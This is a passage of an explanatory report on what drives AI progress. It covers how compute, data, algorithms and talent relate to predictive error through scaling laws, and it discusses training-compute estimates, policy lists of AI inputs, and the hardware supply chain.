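# Compute, Data, Algorithms and Talent: What Drives AI Progress and How These Inputs Relate to Model Error

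## How a model learns and how its error is measured

Developers improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems by using more compute (arithmetic operations), gathering more or better data, finding better algorithms (the methods for building and training a system), or hiring more skilled people. To compare what these inputs contribute, researchers need a measure that works for both small and large systems and detects small changes. Much of the quantitative work uses predictive error, which is how wrong a model's predictions are on data outside its training set. This measure is narrow, and a low error does not guarantee a useful product. But anyone with a model and some new text can compute the error to several decimal places, and it falls in a surprisingly regular way as the inputs grow.

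### Training step by step

A model is a mathematical function that takes in data, such as a stretch of text, and outputs a prediction. The prediction depends on the model's parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the function. The number of parameters, written N, is the model size. Two sets of experiments that recur throughout this subject tested language models across a wide range of sizes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), reports results for models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), covers models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters.

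A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the 16.2 billion words in their collection of web pages came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. The dataset size, written D, is the number of training tokens, or the number of labelled pictures for an image classifier.

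Training starts from parameters with more or less random values and then repeats a short cycle:

1. The training program feeds the model a batch of text.
2. At each position in the text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the token that does come next and computes a score, the loss. Lower is better.
4. Working backwards through the function with the chain rule of calculus, the program finds out, for each parameter, which way and how strongly a small change would move the loss.
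5. It shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues' standard training run repeated this cycle 250,000 times, each time on 512 passages of 1,024 tokens. In total, the model processed about 131 billion tokens. The collection contained 22.9 billion, so the model went through the same text between five and six times. Hoffmann and colleagues had a much larger collection, and none of their runs finished a full pass over it.

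### Training error and predictive error

A model with enough parameters can reach a low training loss by memorizing its training examples and still do badly on new ones, a failure called overfitting. Researchers therefore measure error on data held back from training. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 0.66 billion of their tokens for this purpose. For *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu shuffled each of their datasets and took from it training sets that roughly doubled in size from one to the next. They scored every model on one validation set that shared no examples with any of the training sets. Because the validation set stayed the same, an easier test could not explain why a model trained on more data scored better.

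Held-out data give a fair measure of a model's error only if they stay out of its training set. Web text is often duplicated, so a large training set can contain copies of test passages. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this concern about their own model, Chinchilla. It beat Gopher, an older DeepMind model, on every part of a standard collection of test texts, but it had trained on four times as much data, and leaked test text may have inflated its results. They put more weight on exam-style questions, where they thought leakage was less of a concern.

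The training loss can stand in for the held-out loss only until the training text repeats. Until then, each batch is new to the model when it is scored, so the training loss is a fair but noisy estimate of error on unfamiliar text. Hoffmann and colleagues relied on this, averaging the training loss over neighbouring steps to remove the noise. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports that the smoothed training loss matched the validation loss to roughly the sampling error of the validation loss.

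Hestness and colleagues distinguish between two graphs. A training curve plots error against the number of training steps within a single run. A learning curve plots error against dataset size, and each point comes from a separately trained model. Only the learning curve shows how much error falls when a model is trained on more data.

### Cross-entropy and classification error

For language models the loss is usually cross-entropy. Take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm, change the sign, and average over all n predictions:

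L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

If a model gives the right next token a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is −ln 0.25 = ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The loss would be 0 at a probability of 1 and about 4.61 at a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8.

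Classification error is a cruder measure, the share of cases in which the model's top guess is wrong, regardless of the probabilities. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 and one wrong answer 0.5. Further training raises the right answer's probability to 0.45, still below that of the wrong answer. Cross-entropy drops from 1.39 to 0.80, but classification error doesn't change. A little more training raises the right answer's probability to 0.51, making it the top guess. Cross-entropy falls only to 0.67, while classification error on this example goes from 1 to 0. Training uses cross-entropy because step 4 of the cycle needs a score that responds to small changes in the parameters, and classification error usually doesn't.

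The two measures can therefore fall at different rates in the same experiment. Hestness and colleagues trained image classifiers on growing portions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where random guessing gives a cross-entropy of about 6.9 and a classification error of 99.9%. On their fitted curves, each doubling of the training set cut classification error by about 19% and cross-entropy by about 22%. Top-five error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses, fell by about 29%. The researchers caution that cross-entropy and classification error have different ranges, so the gap between 19% and 22% does not show a difference in how fast the models improved. Still, a claim about how fast error falls is unclear unless it specifies which measure of error it uses.

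Even two cross-entropy figures may not be comparable if the models use different vocabularies. The loss is an average per token, and longer tokens each contain more text to predict, so an equally good model with longer tokens has a higher loss. Kaplan and colleagues note that the constants in their formulas therefore depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Hoffmann and colleagues compared Chinchilla with models from other groups using bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text.

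### Counting the arithmetic

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Our World in Data (2025) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, whereas FLOP per second measures the speed of a machine. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, warns in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* that some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as a single operation. The guide counts it as two, as chip makers usually do, and the formula below uses the same convention.

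You can derive a short formula for a language model's training compute by following a single parameter w as one token goes through the model. Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter is the weight on a connection.

- In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies an incoming number x by w and adds the product to a running total. That is 2 FLOP.
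- In the backward pass it must find how the loss responds to w. It multiplies the error signal from the later layers by x and adds the product to a total that it keeps for w. That is another 2 FLOP.
- It must also hand the error signal on to the earlier layers. It multiplies the signal by w and adds the product to their total, for 2 FLOP more.

So each parameter costs about 6 FLOP per token, two forward and four backward. With N parameters and D tokens, training compute is

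C ≈ 6ND

Step 5 of the cycle, shifting the parameters, adds little computation because it happens only once per batch of tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used this estimate in 2020, and it is still in use. For example, *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets out the same three terms.

Training a model with one billion parameters (N) on 20 billion tokens (D) takes 6ND = 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A machine running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 33 hours. Using the finished model takes much less compute per token, about 2N or two billion FLOP, because it needs only the forward pass. The same training formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which matches the figure in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an article on the European Commission's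 guidelines for general-purpose AI models.

How rough is the rule? Hoffmann and colleagues counted every operation for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals came to between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the emissions from training many different models, puts the coefficient between 5 and 8 and takes 6 as its baseline. Most of the trouble comes from applying the formula where its assumptions fail:

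- **Long passages.** The rule leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in its passage, a mechanism called attention. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, that work overtakes the rest once the passage is longer than about eight times the width of the model (how many numbers it uses to represent one token). For a width of 8,000 this means passages of some 64,000 tokens.
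- **Mixture-of-experts models.** These send each token through only a few of their many blocks of parameters. Epoch AI advises counting only the active blocks.
- **Repeated data.** If the same text goes through the model several times, D in this formula has to count every pass. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accordingly multiplies the number of distinct tokens by the number of passes.
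- **Rival definitions of N.** Kaplan and colleagues left out the table that turns vocabulary entries into numbers, and Hoffmann and colleagues included it. For a large model this hardly matters. In one of the smallest models that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the table holds about sixteen times as many parameters as everything they counted.

### How to read a power law

With error, data, model size and compute all in numbers, researchers can plot one against another. The curve that keeps appearing is a power law. If x is the input, say the dataset size, then

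error = E + k / x^α

Here E is the irreducible error, the floor that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The rest, k / x^α, is the reducible error. Multiplying x by some factor always multiplies the reducible error by the same smaller factor, no matter where on the curve one starts. The exponent α sets the size of that smaller factor, and modest-looking differences in it have drastic consequences:

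| Exponent α | Reducible error after doubling the input | After a tenfold increase | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% of before | 32% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 81% | 50% | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.05 | 97% | 89% | about 1 million times |

Language models are near the bottom of this table when the whole loss is treated as reducible. Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar figure of a few percent per doubling of model size or data.

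Researchers usually draw such curves on log-log axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios: the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Since every tenfold increase in the input lowers the reducible error by the same ratio, every step to the right comes with the same step down, and the curve becomes a straight line. Taking logarithms gives the same result:

log(error − E) = log k − α log x

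The slope is −α, and k only moves the line up or down. Much of the practical appeal of power laws is that a developer can fit the line to cheap small runs and extend it to forecast the error of an expensive one. But the power law holds only over a limited range. In the image experiments of Hestness and colleagues, models trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per class did little better than guessing, and the power law began only above that.

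Error also has a floor, because the data are not fully predictable. The best possible forecast of a fair coin gives each side a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, and no amount of data on past tosses will lower that loss. Text is also partly unpredictable, since many words could follow a given sentence. Wrong labels in a dataset have a similar effect. The floor also makes progress appear to run out well before it does. Suppose the floor, E, is 1.7, the reducible error is 1.0 and α is 0.3. Three successive tenfold increases in the input take the total from 2.7 to 2.2, then 1.95, then about 1.83. The total drops by 19%, 11% and 6%, although the reducible part halves each time.

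Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it from the fit. Its value depends on the dataset. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 1.69 for their text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* gives 1.84 for FineWeb, a collection of web text, and 1.69 for a more heavily filtered version of it.

Some researchers fit the loss without a floor. Kaplan and colleagues did, although they noted that the loss must flatten before it reaches zero. An exponent from such a fit describes the whole loss, while one from a fit with a floor describes only the part above it. This largely explains why Kaplan and colleagues report an exponent of 0.076 for model size and Hoffmann and colleagues report 0.34. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, doubling the size of the one-billion-parameter model from the example above, with its 20 billion tokens unchanged, reduces the loss due to limited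 model size by about a fifth, but the total loss by only about 3%.

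## The standard lists of what drives AI progress

The formulas for predictive error are based on model size, dataset size and compute. Writers on AI policy usually use broader lists to explain past progress, compare countries or forecast. These lists overlap, but the writers disagree on what counts as an input.

### Lists from 2016 to 2026

An early official list from the White House appeared in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It attributed the wave of progress that began around 2010 to big data, better algorithms and more powerful computers, which "built upon each other". Online shops, social media, science and government supplied data for the new algorithms, which in turn relied on faster machines. To show the pace of progress, the council cited the best results in a well-known image recognition contest, where the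 error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, against about 5% for humans. These figures come from a track in which entrants trained on images that the organisers provided, so nobody could win by collecting more pictures. This suggests that most of the fall came from algorithms and computers, though both needed a large labelled collection to work on.

Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed the inputs to AI progress for research on how to govern AI. In *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), he wrote that the key inputs are plausibly compute, talent, data, insight and money, and cited a paper by Tim Hwang on computing power. He asked whether researchers could measure these inputs or find useful proxies for them. He wanted the measurements broken down by organisation and country, with rates of change as well as levels.

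A few paragraphs later, on modelling, Dafoe gave another list: compute, talent, data, investment, time, and indicators such as prior progress and achievements. A model built on these would estimate what he called the AI production function, which gives progress as a function of its inputs. This list omits insight. Dafoe doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a model needs quantities, and insight has no unit. Past achievements leave a record and are useful for forecasting, but they are not an input in the sense used here, since no developer can add more of them.

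The best-known list consists of data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan called these the AI triad in a 2020 paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and noted that computer scientists had long used this division. He summed up modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." His example was GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator. The engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then devised an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters and ran it for days on high-performance computers. Buchanan treats the parameters as part of the algorithm, but in the formula C ≈ 6ND, the number of parameters (N) also helps determine the compute (C). His example therefore leaves it unclear whether model size belongs under algorithms or compute.

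The triad is still in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the three inputs behind frontier progress. It uses broad definitions, in which compute includes hardware, software and infrastructure, and data includes both internet text and artificially generated text. The quality of the data matters as well as the amount.

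The US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) uses a different list in *The Weakest Link* (2025), which compares the United States and China on compute, energy, data and talent. It covers algorithms under talent, because ARI considers research scientists who come up with technical breakthroughs the most important category of worker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks compute, data centres, energy costs and open-source software, which has no separate entry in any of the other lists.

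### Inputs to a training run and inputs to research

Most of these differences depend on where in the process a list begins. A training run takes an algorithm, a dataset and a quantity of arithmetic, and produces a model with a certain loss. Once the code and data are fixed, a beginner who starts the run will get the same model as an expert, apart from random variation. Talent matters earlier, in the research that produces the algorithm and prepares the data.

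*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds its models of AI progress around this distinction. In this account, research uses human labour, existing AI systems and compute to produce more efficient algorithms. Training then combines those algorithms with training compute and data to produce a more capable AI system, which can help with further research.

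Buchanan's triad describes a training run. Dafoe's list mixes the two processes and adds money, which buys chips, electricity, data licences and people's time. Treating money and compute as separate contributions therefore counts some spending twice. Money can still be useful in a forecast, because a company's budget gives some idea of how many chips it will own next year. Energy also contributes mainly through compute, by keeping the chips running.

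Insight similarly overlaps with talent, because it is partly what talented people produce. But it may be worth treating separately, because people can use a published idea without hiring its inventor, and a large research staff may go a long time without a good idea. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, divides the subject differently, treating the size and productivity of the research field, the "key AI inputs" and the supply chain as separate topics.

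Compute is harder to classify because it is used in both processes. Researchers must run experiments to develop and check new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so a limit on compute may also slow algorithmic progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds a third use, which is running copies of an AI model to carry out research tasks. If a company doubles its compute and uses all the new chips for experiments, its next training run may be no larger than the last.

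One publication can contain both kinds of list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves labour out of its three drivers, but when it describes how developers build a model, it lists labour as a resource alongside data and compute, and calls the later stages of training highly labour-intensive.

### Four tests for a proposed input

Four questions help to sort the candidate inputs: whether anyone can measure the input, whether a developer can buy it, whether it can change while the other inputs stay fixed, and whether more of it lowers predictive error.

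The first two questions resemble Dafoe's questions about proxies and about how quickly a developer can buy these assets. The other two together describe what economists call an elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output caused by a one-percent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For a power law, the elasticity is the exponent, so the elasticity of the reducible error k / x^α with respect to x is −α.

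| Candidate | Can anyone measure it? | Can a developer buy it? | Can it change alone? | Does more of it lower error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, in FLOP | Yes, if chips and power are available | No, it changes with model size or the number of tokens processed | Usually, if the developer divides it sensibly between the two |
| Data | Amount yes, quality only roughly | In part | Yes, if new text replaces repeated text | Usually |
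| Algorithms | Only through their effects | Indirectly, by hiring people or copying ideas | Sometimes | Yes, by definition |
| Talent | Headcount yes, skill only roughly | Yes, but slowly | Yes, within research | Only through better algorithms, data or use of compute |
| Insight | No | Only by hiring people who may have it | Yes | Only once someone puts it to use |
| Money | Yes | It is the means of buying | No, it acts through what it buys | Only through what it buys |
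| Energy | Yes, in kilowatt-hours | Yes, where supply allows | Yes, but spare power does nothing without chips | Only by letting more chips run |

No candidate passes all four tests cleanly, and compute does surprisingly badly on the third. Because C ≈ 6ND, a developer who keeps the type of model fixed can raise training compute only by making the model larger or processing more tokens. The effect of "more compute" is therefore the effect of one or both of these changes.

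Algorithms have a different problem. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Under this definition, a new method that saves no compute does not count as an improvement, so the fourth test always comes out positive. Algorithms also cannot always change independently of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger runs, so the size of the improvement depends on how much compute the developer has.

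Outsiders mostly can't see how an AI company divides its research budget among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, though the company itself can look this up. Cunningham and colleagues name this division as one of the biggest unknowns that companies could clear up.

An input can fail a test and still belong on the list. Talent, for example, acts only through other inputs, but there would be no new algorithms without it. The tests are more useful for showing what someone making a claim about an input would have to prove.

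### A cleaned dataset

Suppose a developer removes duplicates, advertisements and garbled pages from a large collection of web text, which halves the number of tokens. A model trained on the remaining text reaches a lower error than one trained on the same number of tokens from the original collection.

The filter's benefit can be listed under data or algorithms. Data is the more obvious heading because the text is better, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would put it there. But the filter is also a method, and it lets the developer reach the same error with less training compute, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency under Cunningham and colleagues' definition. A researcher who measures data only by counting tokens is especially likely to credit algorithms, because the token count falls while the model improves.

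Data cleaning passes the purchase test, since a developer can pay people to do it. It passes the third test because the developer can change only the text and keep the model, the number of tokens processed and the compute the same. It passes the fourth test only if the models trained on cleaned and uncleaned text are tested on the same held-out text, since cleaned text is easier to predict.

### Faster chip-level code

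A kernel is a small program that runs an operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a chip. An engineer who rewrites it may get more useful work out of the same chip. If a new kernel doubles the speed without changing the arithmetic, the 33-hour training run from the earlier example takes about 17 hours and produces the same model with the same loss.

The new kernel could count as more compute or as a better algorithm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes software under compute, and for the developer the new code works like a second machine. But the kernel is also an idea, which other developers can copy at almost no cost, as they could a new training method but not a machine.

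The choice of unit can decide, unnoticed, whether the faster kernel counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Measured in FLOP, the run needs exactly as much compute as before, so algorithmic efficiency has not changed. Measured in chip-hours or dollars, the same result now takes half as much, which looks like an efficiency gain. On the fourth test, the kernel reduces predictive error only if the developer uses the 16 or so hours saved to train a larger model or process more text.

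### Training data written by a stronger model

Developers can also train a model (the student) on text written by a more capable one (the teacher), a method known as distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation naturally falls under data, because the student's developer receives a file of text.

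Much of the file's value comes from the compute used to produce it. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion parameters writes one billion tokens. At about two FLOP per parameter per token, the writing takes 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training a one-billion-parameter student on those tokens once takes 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 33 times less. Training the teacher took a further 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP if its developer used two trillion tokens. The teacher may have thousands of other uses, so there is no single correct way to decide how much of its training compute, if any, to attribute to the student.

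The omission can also make algorithms look better than they are. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress by looking for models that match earlier capabilities with less training compute. A student model would seem very efficient in such a comparison if its teacher's compute were left out.

Distilled data is easy to count in tokens and can often be bought, but it depends on other inputs because someone must first build the teacher model that generates it. For the same reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that distillation can spread advanced capabilities but cannot directly make the most advanced models more capable.

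### Claims that one input matters most

These choices of heading can change the ranking of the inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute in the most compute-intensive models grows about 5 times per year, and algorithmic efficiency roughly 2 to 6 times. Since the two factors multiply, a simple way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. With the upper figure of 6, algorithms get 53% and compute gets 47%. If cleaner data accounted for a factor of 1.5 within that sixfold gain (a number invented for this example) and were counted separately, algorithms would keep a factor of 4 and their share would drop to 41%. Data would get 12%, and compute would rank first with the same 47%. Comparing how much compute older and newer models need to reach the same performance cannot by itself separate better text from better methods. Using the lower figure of 2 changes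 the shares even more, giving compute 70% before any credit is moved to data.

Some claims about what drives AI progress only seem to conflict. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* describes how often people compare data to oil and how much attention policymakers give to data and algorithms. CSET's later *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI* challenges another common belief, that compute would be the main bottleneck. It cites a survey of more than 400 AI researchers and concludes that talent was probably a bigger constraint for most of them. But most researchers don't train the largest models, so compute could still explain much of the progress at the frontier even if the typical researcher needs talent more.

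ARI holds that no input can make up for the lack of another, and that AI systems are only as strong as their weakest input. This is true at the extreme, since a data centre without electricity cannot train a model, but otherwise the inputs can partly substitute for each other. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, a larger model reaches a lower loss even when the amount of text stays the same. A developer with few chips can also buy text generated by a teacher model that someone else paid to train.

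But one input can replace another only up to a point. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines several drivers, including training compute, algorithmic efficiency and improvements made after the main training, into a single figure, equivalent to physical training compute growing more than 30-fold a year. According to a note, this figure reflects the marginal contribution of each input. Because the inputs to training complement one another, the gain from a little more compute today does not show what a thousand times more would achieve if the other inputs stayed the same.

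## Compute and the hardware supply chain

Compute has the clearest unit of all the inputs, but a figure in FLOP is ambiguous until one knows which work it covers. It may cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, or it may also include earlier experiments or running the finished model for users. Researchers estimate each of these differently.

### Training, experiments and use

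If a developer publishes the model size N and the dataset size D, C ≈ 6ND gives the compute of the final run. Developers of the largest models mostly keep these numbers secret, so outsiders estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, supply numbers for an example. They use an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, peaks at 990 trillion operations per second, and they assume that a run achieves 30% of this. A run the size of GPT-4's would then take about 19 million chip-hours, or 39 days on a cluster of 20,000 chips. At $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost about $105 million. If the run achieved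 40% of peak speed instead, it would cost about $79 million.

Spending on experiments is harder to estimate because companies rarely describe unsuccessful runs. Epoch AI estimated it for OpenAI in 2024 by subtracting the cost of final training runs from total spending on research and development compute. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so reports of its cloud spending covered nearly all its compute. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs for models released between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $500 million, or 10% of the roughly $5 billion spent on research and development compute. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and similar work.

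The $5 billion total depends on the number of years over which the research hardware is written down. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) starts from two reported costs: $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for one year's write-down of research hardware. Epoch AI assumed a two-year write-down, which puts the full hardware cost at $2 billion. A four-year write-down would put it at $4 billion, raising the total to $7 billion and lowering the share spent on final training runs to 7%. Under either assumption, most of the compute was used to find out what to train, so a competitor who learns this could build a similar model for much less.

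The best evidence on how much compute goes to running models comes from companies with access to their own records. Sastry and colleagues cite Google's report that running models accounted for 60% of its machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. Nvidia estimated the share at 80% to 90%, and Amazon's cloud business estimated it at 90%. Cloud customers mostly use existing models, whereas companies like OpenAI are trying to build new ones. This may explain why AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the companies that build the most advanced models, so the split at those companies is weak evidence of the split worldwide.

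### How fast training compute has grown

In 2018 Dafoe quoted a doubling time of 3.5 months for training compute, or about 11-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's later figure for the most compute-intensive models is 5-fold a year, a doubling about every five months. Over five years, the faster rate would multiply compute by about 145,000 and the slower one by about 3,100.

Estimates of growth in training compute depend as much on which models are counted as on which years. Most of the best-performing models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 5-fold a year over the same period would have meant a 56-fold increase. The two growth figures are compatible because the largest training runs did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than 3 times GPT-4's training compute without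 clearly outperforming its rivals.

Better chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the computing speed a dollar buys has doubled every two to two and a half years, or grown 32% to 41% a year. At that rate, a developer who wants to raise training compute 5-fold in a year would have to spend about 3.5 to 3.8 times as much on the run. Before 2010, training compute grew roughly in step with chip improvements. Since then, its growth has depended on whether developers can pay for many more chips and whether manufacturers can make them.

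### More compute without a better model

OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern. Epoch AI estimates that it very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many tasks, including coding and search.

Epoch AI explains this by how OpenAI divided the compute between pre-training and post-training. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training, the shorter phase that follows. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways of using compute in post-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training would give the same performance with only $20 million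 of pre-training. These numbers are rough, and Epoch AI notes that the size of the saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a large model takes many experiments and a lot of purpose-made data, and Anthropic's models were already beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. By the article's calculation, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the old trend.

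The smaller run refutes a simple rule that many people had in mind, that a model trained with more compute is always better. It doesn't show that scaling is dead, as some headlines claimed. A scaling law compares models trained by the same method, and it predicts their loss on text, not their skill at coding. OpenAI also hadn't cut its total compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $9 billion in 2025, up from $5 billion the year before, so the company was spending more on experiments while the final run got smaller.

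Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, after which every further increase would be expensive. For this reason, Epoch AI forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it said that shortages of good data could prevent this.

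### Chips and the methods that suit them

This report has so far treated compute as a single number. Hwang (2018), in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, which Dafoe cited, objected to this simplification. His example was the 2016 White House report, which lists more powerful computers as one of three causes of progress without elaborating. Hwang argued that chip design also matters because it determines which calculations a chip can do efficiently.

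The processor in an ordinary computer, the CPU, has a few powerful cores that handle a few tasks at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many weaker cores that work in parallel. Training a neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications, which can be split into many small, identical calculations, so a GPU finishes them sooner even though each core is slower. Two other types of chip are more specialized. A buyer can reconfigure the logic of a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), while an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is fixed for one purpose when it is made. Both use less energy than GPUs and can run a trained model faster, but they are harder to adapt to new methods. Google claimed that its ASIC, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), ran models 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the day. Nvidia replied that the comparison left out Nvidia's newest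 GPUs.

The type of chip also affects where models can run. Phones have limited power, and cars can't wait long for an answer from a distant data centre. Hwang expected specialized chips to let models run on phones, cars and cameras, while training stayed in a few large data centres. This could protect privacy, since photographs would not have to leave the phone, but it would also make surveillance cheaper. If a model is built into a chip, fixing a flaw in the model may require replacing the chip.

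He was right about training. Sastry and colleagues say advanced training uses tens of thousands of chips in very large data centres. His forecast about running models has held mainly for small ones. By the time they wrote, an image generator could run slowly on a phone, but a leading language model in high demand still needed thousands of data-centre chips.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network.

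Most of the necessary algorithms existed before suitable hardware did. Researchers invented backpropagation, the backward calculation in step 4 of the training cycle, in 1963 and later reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, a design suited to images. But they had to train on CPUs, which exchange data with memory through a single channel. Matrix multiplication moves so many numbers through this channel that networks with many layers were impractical to train. Some engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the projects soon ended because there was no mass market to pay for the next version.

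Demand for better video games created a market for GPUs. In the 2000s researchers began to use them for neural networks, a purpose their designers had never imagined. Hooker notes that in 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats, and that a year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hardware probably caused a good deal of the delay, but GPUs were not the only thing that changed. The number of transistors on a chip rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009, as Hwang notes, and the web supplied the pictures for ImageNet. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

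The same thing could be happening now to other ideas. Hooker cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, a rival to the Transformer design used in today's large language models. Chip makers optimize for Transformers, so a rival may look slow partly because nobody has built efficient hardware for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful and advises researchers to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a market. This seems realistic for a company that designs its own chips, like Google, but it is harder for a university group. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if it is used for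 more than three years.

### From chip design to the power supply

Third, Hwang expected governments to fight over chip factories, because factories are few, large and fixed in place, while anyone can copy a published method or a free software tool. Most leading designers of AI chips own no factories and pay other companies to make their chips. American companies had half of the world's semiconductor sales in 2016, but in 2015 about three-quarters of advanced manufacturing capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China.

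A shortage at any stage of the hardware supply chain can mean higher prices, delays or redesigns for AI developers.

Chip design is the first stage. Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU market when Sastry and colleagues wrote. When Nvidia can't meet demand, buyers pay more or wait, and even companies with budgets in the billions have waited months or years for large orders. They can switch to another designer's chips, but Hooker points out that different chips support different operations, so a kernel written for one may run badly on another. Switching therefore means rewriting software. Google reduced its dependence on Nvidia by designing its own chip, the TPU, but still needs another company to manufacture it.

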